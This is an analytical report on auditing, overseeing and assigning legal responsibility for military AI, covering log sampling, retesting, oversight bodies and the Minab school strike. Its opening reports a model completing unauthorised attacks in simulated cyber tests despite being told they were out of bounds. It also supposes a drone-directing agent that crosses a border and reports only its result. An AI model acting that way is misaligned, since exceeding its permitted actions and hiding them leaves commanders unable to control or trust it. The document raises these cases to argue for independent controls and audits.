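The UK government's AI Security Institute found a related problem in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs it continued after the testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and said that the model's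 awareness of being in a simulation could have influenced its behaviour. The rates therefore don't predict how often a deployed version would do this, but they are good evidence that a more capable model can be worse at following its instructions.

Suppose military staff tell an agent to find a convoy using two particular sensor feeds, and neither shows it. If the agent can also direct drones, it might send one across a border, find the convoy and report only its location. The neighbouring country could treat the flight as an incursion even though the agent fired no weapon, and the commander would not know the flight had happened.

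Telling the agent to use only those two feeds would not be enough. The software that controls the drones should reject its command, and a separate log should record what it tried to do. Both controls would work even if the agent ignored its instructions or misreported its actions. They would also slow the agent down, and it might have to abandon the task if it lost contact with the person who could give permission. That makes them harder to sell to a military that buys agents partly for their speed.

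### The evidence of benefit

According to Rivera and colleagues, supporters of military AI expect it to process more information than people can, help them decide faster, and make fewer emotional decisions. Lamparth and colleagues add that cheap, frequent wargames could help states test more ways of deterring an attack and avoiding accidental escalation, but neither team measured any of these benefits.

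The most relevant measured benefit in their papers comes from outside the military. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Schoenegger and others, who found that language-model assistants improved people's forecasts. The result is encouraging because intelligence analysts also make forecasts, but it is little evidence of whether a model helps an officer plan a strike. The savings that companies claimed for an insurer and for L3Harris do not measure military performance either.

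Someone other than the supplier could measure a military benefit by giving analysts the same reports with and without a model, then comparing their times and mistakes. The times would have to include checking the model's work. If a model cut an hour's reading to ten minutes but the analyst needed 40 minutes to check its summary, it would save ten minutes. An analyst who skipped the check would save 50 minutes, but would also accept the model's errors.

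Language models seem most likely to be useful for work such as translating, searching and sorting, where an analyst can check the original document. The wargame results are a weak argument against those uses and a stronger one against asking a model to recommend force when time is short. A commander would benefit most from speed in that situation, but GPT-5.2 was also most extreme in the games with a deadline.

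## Testing and auditing AI on classified systems

In the published experiments, researchers tested public versions of the models with instructions they wrote themselves. Testing what officers use would require access to the military's systems. A full audit would examine the model, the contractor's integration, the usage logs, and the decisions that followed.

Suppose a contractor's platform uses a model to read intelligence reports and mark buildings that may hold weapons. Auditors would test the model on reports about buildings whose contents they already know, and count its mistakes. They would then check which reports the platform sends to the model, what instructions it sends with them, and whether the analyst can tell when an answer is doubtful. The log should show who used the tool, for what purpose, and whether the rules allowed it. Finally, the auditors would check what was actually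 inside the buildings the army struck.

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence that a system would pass the others. The model might read every report correctly while the platform sends it last year's reports, or officers might follow every rule and still bomb a civilian building.

An auditor needs a security clearance, access to the particular system, and independence from the people who build, buy or use it. A lab's cleared engineers aren't independent because they work for the seller, while university researchers are independent but usually lack the clearance or access.

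| What the audit examines | Who can most easily examine it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer, or government testers given the exact version | The developer sells it, and outside testers may see only the commercial version |
| The contractor's integration | The contractor and the Pentagon's testers | The contractor sells it, and the testers are few |
| The log of use | The agency and inspectors general | The agency would be checking itself, and the log may be incomplete |
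| The decisions that followed | Commanders, inspectors general and congressional auditors | The records may not show whether AI played a part |

### The Pentagon's test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The office oversees realistic testing of weapon systems and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. It is independent of the programmes it judges, and its staff can work with classified material.

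US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sharply cut the Pentagon's operational testing office on 27 May 2025. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Military Times (2025) reported that the office would keep 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

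Sources differ on how large the office was before it was cut. Citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, members of the House and Senate armed services committees wrote in an August 2026 letter that the office had gone from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). But GAO's published breakdown by unit adds up to 89 positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. On the lower count, the office lost two-thirds of its civilian positions between May and June, and by January it had about half as many as before the cut.

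GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They also lost secure workspace, which is a particular problem for auditing AI on classified networks because testers need that space to read classified logs.

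The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons, according to GAO. Many newer projects are never added to the list. As of February 2026, it included only 15 of roughly 110 "middle tier" programmes, which use a faster route for prototypes and early fielding. Staff worried that the armed services might choose that route to avoid some tests. The office oversees weapon systems, so it may not review a language model that an agency buys as a cloud service.

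By 31 July 2026 the Pentagon had also removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the members' letter. The members asked the Pentagon to restore the reports and to provide the analysis behind the cuts, which they said it had never shared.

### Other bodies with access

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has the technical staff closest to the labs' models. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) put the office's head in charge of a team that must write the standard assessment due in June 2027. The team will set performance standards, testing procedures and documentation requirements, and decide how demanding tests should be for riskier uses. But the same office awarded the labs their 2025 contracts, so it will be judging its own purchases. The law gives technology, research and purchasing officials seats on the team but does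 not name the test office, although Hegseth could add it.

An inspector general's audit found that the digital office had failed to implement several required controls between Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, and the 437 systems that feed it, MeriTalk reported. Such faults matter for any model that draws on Advana, because even a good model can give a wrong answer from bad data.

#### Inspectors general

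Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside departments, have the strongest formal right to see the records. The law authorises the Pentagon's inspector general to access personnel and materials as the office "determine[s] necessary", as the office reminded officials in its *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). But the defence secretary can stop an audit to protect certain national security interests, such as operational plans, though the inspector general must then tell Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump dismissed the Pentagon's in January 2025.

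Their most relevant recent work is the *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*. The Department of War OIG's listing shows that the final report and its one recommendation are classified, and that the recommendation remains open. The NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) gives an unclassified summary. The evaluation found that NGA, which has run Maven's image analysis since December 2022, had made "significant progress" in integrating and fielding it but had no formal process for prioritising, standardising or sustaining its AI capabilities.

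This finding is about management. The evaluation's stated objective was to assess how well NGA had integrated and fielded Maven, and the summary gives no error rates and mentions no strikes. The digital office took over the parts of Maven that NGA did not, so the evaluation may not have covered the language models in Palantir's part of the system.

On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began checking what officials had done about open recommendations from five earlier reports, including one on Maven. The same office listed an evaluation in May of how well the department had carried out its plan for reducing civilian harm (Department of War OIG, 2026). That evaluation is more closely related to the consequences of decisions, but its stated objective does not mention AI.

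#### Congress and its auditors

GAO is outside the Pentagon, which makes it more independent than an inspector general. It has cleared staff and a legal right to records, although it cannot sue to obtain records the president designates as foreign intelligence. Its auditors examine documents, question officials and assess how an agency does its work, but they do not normally run weapons tests.

GAO found in a January 2026 report on AI purchasing that the Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials learned that they could not hold vendors accountable for weekly deliverables that the contracts had not clearly specified, and they added performance measures to later contracts. Auditors have the same problem, because it is hard to say that a model failed when no document specifies how accurate it had to be.

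The armed services and intelligence committees can demand classified briefings and withhold money. According to Lawfare, the 2026 defence act lets them see more of the Pentagon's legal analysis of autonomous weapons. The act also requires every intelligence agency to track the effectiveness, safety and lawfulness of its AI systems. NGA is one of those agencies, so the requirement should cover its part of Maven.

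The committees still work mostly from what the department tells them. TechRadar's *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* reports that Pentagon officials have boasted of using AI to write reports for Congress. That may be harmless if someone checks the reports carefully, but a model's mistake could reach the people who are supposed to oversee its use.

#### The Commerce Department's AI centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that is neither an AI vendor nor part of the military, works with companies and agencies to evaluate the security of AI models. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making it the government's main institution for frontier AI safety. A June executive order asked companies for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's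 *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

Early access could reveal dangerous abilities in a lab's general model, but not how a contractor had connected that model to targeting data or how Claude Gov differed from the public Claude. The centre could test those versions too, but only if the Pentagon and the companies supplied them. The 2026 defence act allows for this by requiring the Pentagon's assessment method to include a way to use other agencies' evaluations.

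### How many records an auditor must read

An auditor who gets the log will usually have far too much to read. Pentagon staff had created 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026), and each agent can generate many records. Auditors usually read a random sample instead.

Suppose 1% of logged uses break a rule. A record drawn at random then has a 99% chance of being clean. If the auditor draws *n* records, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one breach is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For that to reach 95%, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.05:

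*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

If 1% of uses break a rule, an auditor must read 299 randomly chosen records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. If 0.1% do, the auditor must read 2,995. The number of records needed is roughly three divided by the breach rate.

At five minutes a record, 299 records take about 25 hours and 2,995 take about 250, or more than six working weeks for one person. That is practical for an important system. But these samples are large enough only if the reader recognises every breach. If readers notice only half of them, the auditor needs 598 records at the 1% rate, because only 0.5% of records contain a breach that readers would notice.

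A network can also have many breaches even if an audit sample contains none. If 299 random records contain no breach, the auditor can be fairly confident that the breach rate is below 1%. On a network with a million uses a month, there could still be almost 10,000 breaches a month.

#### Missing records

The sample can represent only the uses that the log records. Suppose officers use a system 100,000 times and break a rule 1,000 times, a rate of 1%. Of those breaches, 950 happen in a field tool that accounts for 5,000 of the uses and keeps no log. The log then holds 95,000 records with 50 breaches, a rate of about 0.05%. An auditor who samples 299 of those records has only about a 15% chance of finding a breach, and will probably report that the system is clean.

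Reading more of the log would not help much, because most of the breaches are not recorded in it. The auditor first has to check that the log is complete, for example by comparing it with the number of requests the servers processed or missions flown. Edge devices need to store their own records for collection after each mission, or the audit may miss the uses closest to the weapon.

#### Biased samples

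The same formula fails if the agency chooses the records. If an official supplies 299 examples from a well-run headquarters, the auditor learns only about that headquarters. Even an honest choice can mislead, for example if the agency supplies records from the first week of a deployment, when everyone has just been trained.

The auditor should separate the whole log by type of use, then use random numbers to draw 299 records from the targeting records alone. If one record in 200 concerns targeting and the rest are memos and translations, a random sample of 299 from the whole log will contain only one or two targeting records on average.

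Auditors would also have to sample whole jobs and read every request in each one, because a contractor's software may split a targeting job into requests that look innocent on their own. This is possible only if the platform labels which job each request belongs to. Developer-run classifiers might flag suspicious records for extra reading, but auditors could not use those records to estimate how common breaches are.

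Wrong answers are harder to count than breaches of rules, which an auditor can often recognise from the record. If an AI system marks a building as a weapons store, the auditor needs evidence from the ground to know whether it was one, and an army may never collect that evidence.

### Retesting after updates

An audit describes the system as it was on the day of the test. Labs replace their models every few months, and Hegseth's January 2026 strategy made access to new models within 30 days of public release a purchasing criterion. If a thorough evaluation takes four months, it may describe a model the military no longer uses.

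Running AI models in several contractors' products multiplies the testing required. If the Pentagon can run three labs' models in each of five contractors' products, and each lab releases three versions a year, there are 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 combinations to test every year. A contractor that fine-tunes a model creates another version, which may be better at the contractor's task but worse at refusing forbidden ones. New instructions or a new data source can also change the answers, even if the model stays the same.

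Comparing average scores isn't enough to show that an update is safe, because the new model can make different mistakes at the same rate. An old model and a new one might each answer 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. If the old one failed on blurred photographs and the new one fails on reports that contain the word "not", analysts who have learned to distrust the model's answers about blurred photographs will be looking for the wrong mistakes. Testers should therefore compare the two models' answers to each question and tell users what has changed.

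Officials told GAO that AI needs continuous testing because a model's performance can deteriorate. Staff at the Commerce Department's standards institute said that well-defined, universal tests do not yet exist. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, repeatedly runs leading models through the same tests to see how results change. White House purchasing guidance says that test data should resemble real data and stay hidden from the vendor, so that the vendor cannot train the model to pass. The guidance exempts national security systems, but this method would suit them well.

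The Pentagon tested and approved each new version of Claude before installing it. It could use that pause to run a fixed set of secret tests on every version, and reserve longer trials with real crews for changes in the model's task or its access to weapons. The log should record which version gave each answer and the contractor's instructions at the time. Otherwise, an auditor who finds a bad answer may be unable to reproduce it months later.

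Testing every version might delay a fix for a known fault, or leave soldiers with an older model while an adversary uses a newer one. The risk of delay is a good reason to automate the short tests, but a weaker reason to skip them for a tool that helps choose targets.

### OpenAI's programme for oversight bodies

In August 2026, OpenAI promised democratic governments' oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over the next year to help with the shortage of people and tools (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026). OpenAI also plans to pilot tools that help reviewers examine the inputs, outputs and software actions behind an AI-assisted decision. The oversight bodies would keep control of the evidence and findings, which OpenAI would not see.

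Software that could read every record would remove the need to rely on a sample of 299, and it might connect requests that look harmless on their own. Reviewers would still have to read a random sample themselves to estimate how many breaches the software missed.

Using a supplier's model to check that supplier's work is awkward, because a model that wrote a bad summary might miss its own mistake when reviewing it. OpenAI says the tools will work with other companies' models "where feasible", which would let an inspector general use a competitor's model, but the credits are for OpenAI's own products.

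The sum is also small, at 2.5% of the maximum value of OpenAI's 2025 Pentagon award alone, and oversight bodies in several countries might share it. It may pay for a few useful pilots, but it would not pay for rebuilding the Pentagon's test office.

OpenAI's programme could cover classified use, since its stated subject is national security and it restricts the evidence to authorised officials. But the announcement doesn't mention an oversight body or a classified network. An inspector general would need the logs, a secure room, and permission to run the software where the logs are kept. OpenAI can't grant any of these, and credits for an internet service are of little use on a network cut off from the internet.

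OpenAI said in its July principles that it would not support using its technology to get around audit requirements. It could make each military sale conditional on a complete log that is open to the inspector general. That would probably help auditors more than the credits, though the Pentagon would have to agree.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", covers the development and deployment of frontier models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

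Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the accord does not set a single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to agree on standards.

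External auditors would still improve oversight of the model itself. The accord asks companies to ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. If an auditor found that a lab's controls failed to prevent this, the finding would matter to any army planning to let that model control drones.

Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls. The risks it names are cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to systems. They do not include wrong target recommendations or surveillance of Americans. Palantir and Anduril did not sign the accord, so it gives an auditor no right to inspect the software they build around a model.

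A lab also cannot give its auditor access that it does not have. Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon was running it, so an auditor hired by Anthropic would have had none either. OpenAI says it runs safeguards on the classified network. Its auditor could in principle examine those, but only with a clearance and the Pentagon's permission. The companies could agree at their meetings to hire cleared auditors to test the military versions of their models, but the accord does not oblige the Pentagon to give those auditors access.

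## Who is answerable when an AI-assisted operation causes wrongful harm

An auditor with full access could establish how a mistaken strike happened, but someone would still have to decide who is answerable for it. In the hypothetical strike below, four parties contribute to the mistake, and each can blame another.

### One strike, four links

An informant reports that a radio unit left a compound in the spring, and that the building is now a clinic, which has kept the unit's mast. The developer's model is summarising hundreds of such reports, and its summary omits the clinic and describes a compound with a mast, occupied by a radio unit. The contractor's software gives communications sites a high score, so it ranks the compound fourth of 60 proposed targets. An analyst sees the summary, the rank and a photograph of the mast, and approves the target after 90 seconds. The commander orders attacks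 on the whole list, and the attack on the compound kills 19 patients and nurses.

**The developer** knew from its tests that the model sometimes leaves out a negation or a change over time, say in one summary in 200, but it knew nothing about this compound. It could have reduced the error rate, told the contractor about it, or declined to sell the model for targeting. It owed the contractor a model that performed as described. It may also have owed the people in the clinic a legal duty of care, but the law on this is unsettled, and the human rights due diligence expected of companies is not legally binding.

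**The contractor** knew that busy staff would rely on its ranking. It could have shown the informant's own words beside the summary, or lowered the rank of any target that rested on a single report. But it owed the Pentagon what the contract specified, and if the contract called for speed and didn't mention the source text, the contractor may have fully complied.

The analyst knew only what was on the screen. Opening the original report would have exposed the mistake, but doing that for every target would have taken four minutes each, or four hours for the whole list instead of an hour and a half. The analyst owed the commander an honest check within the time allowed.

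The commander knew his staff had compiled the list quickly. He could have shortened it, allowed more time, or required a second source for any building in a town. He also had the greatest duty, because the law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.

If one summary in 200 were wrong, a list of 1,000 targets would include about five false ones. If analysts caught three, two would remain, and the commander could foresee roughly two wrongful strikes without knowing where they would fall. People who study military AI call this an accountability gap, in which harm occurs and no party in the chain had both the knowledge and the duty to prevent it. The developer knew the error rate but had no clear duty to the victims, while the commander had that duty but did not know about the clinic.

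### What international law requires

A state answers for what its armed forces do. If the strike broke the law of armed conflict, the state owes reparation and cannot avoid it by blaming a company's software. But a mistaken strike that kills civilians may still be lawful if the attackers took feasible precautions and reasonably believed that the target was military. The state's lawyers would argue that an urgent campaign allowed only 90 seconds, which is a weak defence if the state itself chose the pace.

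Even a clear breach may have no consequences, since the International Court of Justice can hear a case only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the plane as a fighter, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) treats this as a case of automation bias. Iran sued, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Iran's case relied partly on a 1955 treaty that the United States has since left.

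An individual who wilfully attacks civilians commits a war crime, and courts have disagreed over whether recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, is enough. The analyst's mistake under pressure was neither wilful nor reckless. The commander's case is harder because he could foresee some wrongful strikes. But every large campaign carries that risk, so a prosecutor would have to show that he ignored an unusually serious one. Crootof thinks the high bar for war crimes is appropriate but leaves a loophole for accidents.

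American military law also punishes dereliction of duty, for which negligence can be enough. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the accused had a duty and neglected it. If no order required the analyst to open the original report, failing to open it might not be an offence.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It does not fit this strike well, because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A computer program cannot be that subordinate, so if the analyst committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this doctrine.

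States that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also have a duty under Article 36 to determine, before using a new weapon, means or method of warfare, whether it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons. In the example, lawyers would have approved the missile years ago. They might never have reviewed the ranking software, because it is debatable whether a tool that only informs a decision is a means or method of warfare. If they had, they would probably have approved it, since staff can use it lawfully. Someone else later set the 90-second limit that made the software dangerous.

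### The view that the commander remains responsible

Some people reject the idea of a responsibility gap. They hold the commander fully responsible because he decided to attack, to trust the list and to give the analysts so little time. Commanders have always acted on maps, informants and radar that might be wrong, and a mapmaker's error did not relieve them of the duty to check. Talk of a gap may even do harm by giving commanders something else to blame. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), said during the Iran war that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

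This view is right about where the main duty lies, but less persuasive about what happens when a commander fails in that duty. In 2015 a US strike on a hospital in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people, and the Pentagon gave 16 service members administrative punishments but prosecuted none of them. In 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

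Commanders were answerable for both strikes in principle, and neither mistake is known to have started with an AI model, so the problem did not begin with AI. AI could make it worse by letting one commander approve far more targets than he can examine. He may also have little say over the pace if his orders come from the White House. He would then bear "full responsibility" for decisions made under a deadline he could not refuse, though he could have refused to use the software.

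### Suing the American companies

The families of the clinic's victims would have little hope of suing the US government in its own courts, which leaves the contractor and the developer as possible defendants. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows negligence suits against the government, excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in a foreign country.

The companies' first defence would come from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father sued the manufacturer because the escape hatch opened outwards, as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court held that a supplier has a defence if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned of the equipment's dangers. In April 2026, the Court restated this test in *Hencely v. Fluor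 Corp* and added that it would generally not protect the seller of an off-the-shelf product.

An ordinary commercial language model looks much like a stock product, since the Pentagon never specified how it should interpret text. A lab would have more protection for a version trained to military requirements, at least for the features the Pentagon asked for. If a contract demanded "minimal refusal rates", for example, the lab could rely on that clause against a family who argued that the model should have refused the task. The test also gives suppliers a reason to disclose the dangers they know about, because hiding one can lose them the defence.

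*Hencely* concerned a second defence, which lower courts had created by extending the government's immunity for combatant activities to contractors working under military command. Fluor, a logistics contractor, employed an Afghan at Bagram Airfield who was secretly working for the Taliban. In 2016 he made a bomb with tools he had checked out at work and killed five people. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, was left with a fractured skull and brain injuries, and sued Fluor for negligence. The lower courts ruled for Fluor on the basis of this defence, although the Army had found that Fluor failed to supervise the man as its contract required.

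The Supreme Court reversed the lower courts by six votes to three, holding that federal law does not block such a suit when the government neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's conduct. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), courts must now make a "conduct-specific inquiry" instead of applying a blanket rule.

If the contract required the ranking software to display the informant's words beside each summary, and the software did not, the families' claim would resemble Hencely's. If the contract didn't mention such a display, the claim might still survive. The Court repeated an example from *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity. State law may still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can comply with both the contract and state law.

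But Hencely sued over a company's supervision of its own worker. Here a commander ordered the attack, and a court could well treat it as the military's own decision. In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling*, a commentator said contractors would have to show "a close link between the challenged conduct and a specific federal policy". That may not be difficult when the military itself approved the target.

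According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that negligence suits against military contractors would draw courts into combat decisions and sensitive documents, because contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military. His concern applies strongly to targeting software, because a contractor's obvious defence is that an analyst and a commander approved the target.

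The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. The court may dismiss the case if the parties cannot argue it without that evidence. *Hencely* does not remove this barrier. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit on state secrets grounds even though the defendant was a company rather than the government. Former prisoners had accused Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of helping to arrange their secret transfer by the CIA.

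Crootof wrote the day after the ruling that contractors are indemnified from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. This overstates the law, because *Boyle* protects suppliers only under certain conditions. But a foreign family may still go uncompensated, because it would have to prove what a classified system did. Congress could also pass a law to block the suits that *Hencely* allows, as it did for suits over atomic weapons testing.

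### Maven and the school in Minab

The closest real case happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other counts are as high as 175.

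Centcom planned its attacks with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 kinds of data. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. After 38 days they had hit more than 13,000, according to White House figures in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

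The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The officials who chose the target used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school, according to a *New York Times* report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The site therefore went into Maven with its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

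Officials told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is not clear why they expected this. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but said users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

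The evidence for the main claims varies a great deal:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| American missiles hit the school | A preliminary Pentagon review, as officials described it; the government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The targeting database still listed the school as a military site | Unnamed officials involved in the unreleased inquiry |
| Staff relied too much on Maven's AI | The same officials |
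| The attack was a war crime | A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude this |
| Maven's software malfunctioned | No public evidence; Palantir says there is none |
| Claude or another language model misread the site | Speculation |
| An AI system decided on the attack by itself | Nothing in the public reporting establishes this |

A wrong label in a database is enough to explain the mistake without a language model. The speculation about Claude was understandable, because the strike came a day after Trump's order against Anthropic and the military was reportedly still using Claude.

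If the officials' account is right, knowledge and duties were as scattered at Minab as in the hypothetical strike. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 apparently had no part in the attack. Palantir apparently had no contractual duty to look for old data. Centcom had to verify the target, but some of its staff thought the software would catch the problem.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some inconsistencies. This suggests that an automated check was feasible before February. But American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, because doing so could discourage companies from making repairs.

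Officials well above the targeting staff made some of the decisions that mattered. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, so whoever skipped this one may have broken no rule. It is uncertain whether a review would have identified the school, but it would have addressed a common kind of error. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan.

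In September, the UN mission found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". It classified the offence as launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. If the mission is right, existing criminal law may already cover the strike, and the loophole for accidents does not apply. But the mission's report is not binding, and the United States denies the claims, as Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported.

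The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. It opened a formal investigation in March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). A general from outside Centcom submitted a first version of the report in April, and Centcom has held it since, according to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent. In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November, after the vote, the Pentagon had still not given a cause, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026) on the Russian news site 72news.ru.

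Congress has not held anyone to account either. On 10 November the House voted 211 to 204 to send an impeachment resolution against Hegseth to committee, which effectively killed it. One charge was that he had ignored laws meant to minimise civilian casualties (CBS News, *House blocks Massie's effort to impeach Hegseth, voting to kill resolution*). Democrats have promised to investigate his Pentagon when they take control in January (NPR, *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth*, 2026).

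### Remedies and whose behaviour they would change

#### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Under a 1958 law, the Pentagon can indemnify contractors for unusually hazardous work. It does not appear to be public whether any frontier lab has such a promise. A Pentagon indemnity would make companies more willing to sell and give them less reason to be careful. It would help the clinic's families only if they first won in court or reached a settlement. If the developer instead had to indemnify the contractor for harm from faults the developer knew about and did not disclose, it would have a financial reason to report that its model drops negations.

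#### Records

A duty to keep records would mostly affect analysts and commanders. If the log recorded how long the analyst had spent on the clinic and whether anyone had opened the informant's report, an investigator could tell whether the analyst had been careless or had faced an impossible deadline. Officers who expected that scrutiny might allow more time for review.

Minab shows that keeping a record is not enough, since the analyst's 2019 note did no good. The software would have to show such notes to the person approving the target. Some experts also want automated checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any anomaly, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

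#### Incident reports

Incident reports would change the behaviour of developers and contractors most, because these firms cannot fix faults that nobody tells them about. Palantir's new function is some evidence that a supplier will act once it learns of a failure. Reports of near misses would be especially useful, because they would arrive before anyone died. But staff might hide these mistakes if reporting one could end a career. American aviation reduces this problem by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA.

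Reports to Congress are meant to hold the Pentagon's leaders accountable, and their effect depends on the deadline. The House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit its report on the Minab strike within 30 days of completing it. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months, so the Pentagon could delay submission by leaving it unfinished. A deadline counted from the date of the strike would be harder to avoid.

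#### Compensation

Crootof wants a mechanism to compensate civilians harmed in war, including by accidents for which nobody is criminally liable. By October the United States had not announced any compensation for the Minab families, according to the journalist Jeremy Scahill in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026).

Compensation would help victims, but it might change military behaviour less than hoped. Paying $250,000 for each of 150 deaths at Minab would cost $37.5 million, less than 0.1% of the Pentagon's $48 billion estimate for the war's operations and munitions. A formal finding that named the cause would probably embarrass commanders more than the payment would. The payment might matter more if it came from the budget of the command that carried out the strike.

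#### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the party the law holds liable pays for the harm even if nobody proves it was at fault. Suppose a check for outdated intelligence costs $2 million a year and would prevent one strike like Minab every ten years. At the figure above, the check would save an average of $3.75 million a year in compensation. A party that had to pay for every wrongful strike would buy the check, but it might not if it had to pay only when a court found it negligent.

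The effects of liability depend largely on which party bears it. If developers were strictly liable, they might refuse to sell for targeting, since they would be paying for harm from uses they cannot see. Critics of such sales would welcome that. If contractors were liable, they would probably add safeguards and raise their prices, but they do not set the pace of a campaign or keep the military's databases up to date.

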